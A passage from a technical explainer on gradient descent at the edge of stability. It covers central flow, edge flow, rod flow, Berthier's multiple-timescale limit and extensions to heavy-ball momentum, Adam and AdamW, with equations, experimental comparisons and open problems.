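$$\min_P\ \operatorname{tr}P+\frac1{\eta^2}\,\nabla L^\top P^{-1}\nabla L\qquad\text{such that } 2P-H \text{ has no negative eigenvalue}.$$

The first term favours long steps, subject to the constraint of local stability. So RMSProp adapts to the Hessian even though it computes only gradients. The second term is a defect, because minimising $\nabla L^\top P^{-1}\nabla L$, the speed at which the loss falls, slows training. In the experiments, step sizes chosen with the first term alone reduced the loss faster. Raising $\eta$ weakens the second term, which is another reason larger learning rates help.

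### The delay at the threshold

Just after the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, the central flow is briefly further from gradient descent than plain gradient flow is. It holds the sharpness down at once, whereas real training has to wait for the oscillation to grow. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe this delay with two equations. Converted to flow time, with $z=S-2/\eta$ for the excess sharpness and $x>0$ for the size of the oscillation, they are

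$$\frac{dx}{dt}=z\,x,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=r-\tfrac12\,c\,x^2.$$

These equations have the same form as the predator-prey equations in ecology, since sharpness amplifies the oscillation and the oscillation reduces the sharpness. If $r$ and $c$ are constant, the solution follows a closed loop. Both $\ln x$ and $z$ return to their starting values after each loop, so their average rates of change are zero. The first equation then implies that the average excess sharpness is zero, and the second that the average of $x^2$ is $2r/c$. This is the central flow's variance, derived without assuming that the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$.

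The same equations give the size of the first overshoot. If the oscillation has size $x_0$ when the sharpness crosses the threshold, and $x_0$ is small, the excess peaks at

$$z_{\max}^2=r\left[\ln\frac{2r}{c\,x_0^2}-1\right].$$

In the valley example, a smaller initial disturbance $x_0$ leads to a higher peak in sharpness and a larger oscillation afterwards. With $x_0=10^{-3}$, the sharpness peaks at 10.30 and the oscillation then grows to 0.50. With $x_0=10^{-8}$, the sharpness peaks at 10.57 and the oscillation grows to 0.85, six times the balanced value of 0.141.

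The second value of $x_0$ is realistic. Before the threshold, an oscillation along the top eigenvector should shrink exponentially towards zero. Regis and Chewi found that in practice it stops shrinking at a small value. They traced this to rounding from storing the weights in 32-bit arithmetic, which disturbed the weights by around $10^{-8}$ in their runs. So when a network begins to stabilise itself depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic.

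*Edge Flow* builds a complete model around the equation for $x$. It tracks the centre $\bar w$, the direction $u$ and the size $x$ of the oscillation:

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=-\tfrac12\bigl[\nabla L(\bar w+xu)+\nabla L(\bar w-xu)\bigr],$$

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2\bigl(H-(u^\top Hu)\,I\bigr)u,\qquad\frac{dx}{dt}=\Bigl(S-\frac2\eta\Bigr)x.$$

The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, which already contains the term $\frac12x^2\nabla S$. The second equation turns $u$ towards the top eigenvector. When $x=0$, the model is gradient flow, and $x$ can't grow until the sharpness passes $2/\eta$. A numerical step requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, which is about three times as much computation as a gradient descent update and far less than a step of the central flow.

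On a convolutional network with $\eta=0.02$, both flows stayed close to the training trajectory and even closer to each other. Only edge flow reproduced how the sharpness first overshot the threshold and then oscillated around it with decreasing amplitude.

The model also suggests ways to soften the loss spikes at the onset. In a small three-layer network, starting from a larger oscillation reduced both the overshoot and the spike, as the formula for $z_{\max}$ implies. Solving the equation for the centre with eight numerical steps per update instead of one suppressed the spike without disturbing the stabilisation. The paper concludes that the spike comes from taking too long a step where the path turns sharply, and proposes smaller steps near the onset or a little noise along the top eigenvector. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tried them on a large model. A finer numerical solution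 also changes the frequency of the swings, and one step per update matched real training best, so the agreement in timing depends partly on an error in the numerical method.

A fourth model treats the oscillation statistically. In *Gradient descent at the Edge of Stability*, Chodron de Courcel (2026) couples the average path to the covariance of the fast oscillations. The key quantity in this mean-fluctuation model is an effective free energy, which is the loss plus a curvature term resembling entropy.

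### Three timescales

All these derivations are informal. The usual way to justify a differential equation is to let the step size $\eta$ go to zero, but that does not work here because the threshold $2/\eta$ then goes to infinity and training never reaches it.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposes a different limit, in which $\eta$ stays fixed and the loss is split into $g+\varepsilon h$. Here $g$ is a valley with a whole set of minimisers, and $\varepsilon h$ is a gentle slope along its floor. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, descent along the floor slows while the curvature of the walls stays comparable to $2/\eta$. Dividing the loss by $\varepsilon$ and multiplying the step size by $\varepsilon$ gives the same iterates, so this is also the limit of very steep walls and correspondingly small steps.

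Three timescales then separate. The weights cross the valley at every update, the loop between sharpness and oscillation takes on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ updates, and the drift along the floor takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ these are of order 1, 100 and 10,000 updates. Berthier uses the standard method of multiple scales, expanding the iterates in powers of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and treating the three times as independent variables. The leading term is the central flow, which is gradient flow of $h$ along the valley floor, constrained to places where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Oscillations and swings in sharpness appear in the next term, so their size shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

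His smallest example is the two-parameter valley from above with $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.01 and two extra terms, one proportional to $x^3$ and one equal to $-\varepsilon x$. The cubic term damps the loop, as happens in real networks. The linear term keeps pushing the weights slightly off the line $x=0$. Without it, the oscillation decays for so long before the threshold that the overshoot no longer shrinks with $\varepsilon$, and the central flow is the wrong limit. Berthier therefore has to assume that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. He also says that the method matches terms without bounding the ones it leaves out, and he presents his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

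### One function of two consecutive iterates

Regis and Chewi connect the central flow to their own rod flow, which treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and half-length. Their starting point is the edge coupling, which Litman introduced earlier in 2026:

$$A(w,w')=L(w)+L(w')-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative of the edge coupling with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w'=w-\eta\nabla L(w)$, which is one gradient descent update from $w$ to $w'$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w'$ to zero gives an update from $w'$ back to $w$. Both conditions hold only if gradient descent stays at $w$ or alternates forever between $w$ and $w'$. Alternating pairs of iterates are therefore critical points of the edge coupling, just as stationary iterates are critical points of the loss.

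Now let $\bar w$ be the midpoint and $\delta$ half the difference between the two points. Half the edge coupling is

$$\Psi(\bar w,\delta)=\tfrac12\bigl[L(\bar w+\delta)+L(\bar w-\delta)\bigr]-\frac1\eta\|\delta\|^2.$$

If the Hessians at the two ends agree, a stable alternation is a minimum of $\Psi$ in $\bar w$ and a maximum in $\delta$. So rod flow goes downhill in the first and uphill in the second:

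$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=-\tfrac12\bigl[\nabla L(\bar w+\delta)+\nabla L(\bar w-\delta)\bigr],\qquad
\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\tfrac12\bigl[\nabla L(\bar w+\delta)-\nabla L(\bar w-\delta)\bigr]-\frac2\eta\,\delta.$$

The midpoint moves exactly as in edge flow. For a short rod the second equation is approximately $d\delta/dt=(H-\frac2\eta I)\,\delta$, so the rod grows along directions sharper than $2/\eta$ and shrinks along all others. An earlier version of rod flow couldn't follow training through the threshold because its measure of the rod's length also included the steady drift of the weights, which the new equation leaves out.

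To get the central flow from the same function, Regis and Chewi replace the loss near $\bar w$ with its quadratic approximation and the matrix $\delta\delta^\top$ with a general covariance $\Sigma$:

$$L(\bar w)+\tfrac12\bigl\langle H-\tfrac2\eta I,\ \Sigma\bigr\rangle.$$

They then maximise over $\Sigma$. If every eigenvalue of $H$ is below $2/\eta$, the maximum is at $\Sigma=0$. If some eigenvalues equal $2/\eta$ and the rest are smaller, any covariance confined to the eigenvectors of those equal to $2/\eta$ also attains the maximum. If any eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, there is no maximum. Requiring a maximum to exist throughout training keeps the path within $S\le2/\eta$ and gives the same $\Sigma$ that Cohen and colleagues found.

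In Berthier's terms, rod flow averages only over the flip at each update, while the central flow also averages over the slower loop. This explains why a rod points in only one direction at a time, even though holding down two eigenvalues requires oscillation in two. The rod turns back and forth between the two directions. Regis and Chewi checked this on a small fully connected network with two eigenvalues at the threshold. They averaged $\delta\delta^\top$ over longer and longer windows and measured its distance from $\Sigma$, on a scale where very different matrices score near 1 and almost identical ones near 0. The distance fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

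### Heavy ball, Adam and AdamW

With momentum, the threshold itself changes. In a mode of curvature $s$, the heavy-ball update is

$$w(k+1)=(1+\beta-\eta s)\,w(k)-\beta\,w(k-1).$$

The alternating sequence $w(k)=(-1)^k$ satisfies the momentum update only if $\eta s=2(1+\beta)$, so the threshold for $s$ is $2(1+\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ at $\beta=0.9$. Regis and Chewi multiply the gradient by $1-\beta$ in their update, which raises the threshold to $38/\eta$ at the same $\beta$.

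Their edge coupling for heavy ball uses two consecutive pairs of position and momentum, and yields both a rod flow and a central flow. For Adam, which combines momentum with the rescaling of RMSProp, they replace the ordinary squared distance between the two points with one weighted by $\sqrt\nu$. The same construction covers AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every update. These central flows are new, since Cohen and colleagues had none for any method with momentum.

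Regis and Chewi tested rod flow and the central flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. For gradient descent they also tested edge flow and the mean-fluctuation model. In all four models the sharpness levelled off at $2/\eta$, and all four stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the iterates than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on the first two networks, with an error three to four times smaller than that of the next best model. On the transformer the models' errors were within a factor of two of each other, and the central flow was slightly more accurate than the rest.

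For Adam with its usual settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, rod flow and the central flow were 20 to 30 times closer to the training trajectory than Adam's small-step limit was on two of the networks, and about six times closer on the convolutional network.

In these comparisons, each flow started from the network's real weights 500 or 1,000 updates before the threshold and ran for 1,500 or 3,000 updates after it. They are good tests of the onset but weaker evidence about a whole training run. In a longer run on the fully connected network, the tracking error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and roughly doubled when a third did. The error was still more than ten times smaller than gradient flow's.

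### Open problems

None of these models comes with a proof that it stays close to gradient descent on a general loss. The closest result is from 2023, when Damian and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent approximately follows a path constrained to the stable region, with only one eigenvalue at the threshold. Berthier's limit covers several eigenvalues but isn't rigorous, and Regis and Chewi rely on experiments to show that their flows are accurate.

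All the flows also assume full batches, which hardly anyone uses for large networks. Beneventano (2026) explains why comparing the sharpness with $2/\eta$ is not a valid diagnostic for minibatch training, and argues for a separate notion, the edge of stochastic stability. Minibatch training moves towards lower curvature more strongly than full-batch training does, but Cohen and colleagues note that there may be no deterministic path for the noisy weights to oscillate around. They suggest that a differential equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

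The rise in sharpness is an input to the models, given by a rate $r$ that has to be computed from the network at each moment. In the two-weight linear network of an earlier section, the sharpness can be worked out by hand, and it rises towards the solution. For networks in general, nobody has explained why $r$ is so often positive or which layers are responsible. If $r$ stays negative, the sharpness never reaches $2/\eta$ and gradient flow remains a good description.

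There is no formula for test error either. Simulating one of these flows gives a set of weights whose error can be measured on new data, but nothing corresponds to the sum over modes that gives the risk in least squares. Cohen and colleagues deliberately left generalisation out of their study, partly because the best test performance usually also needs small batches. In their theory, a larger step size confines training to flatter regions, but they don't address whether the networks found there make better predictions.
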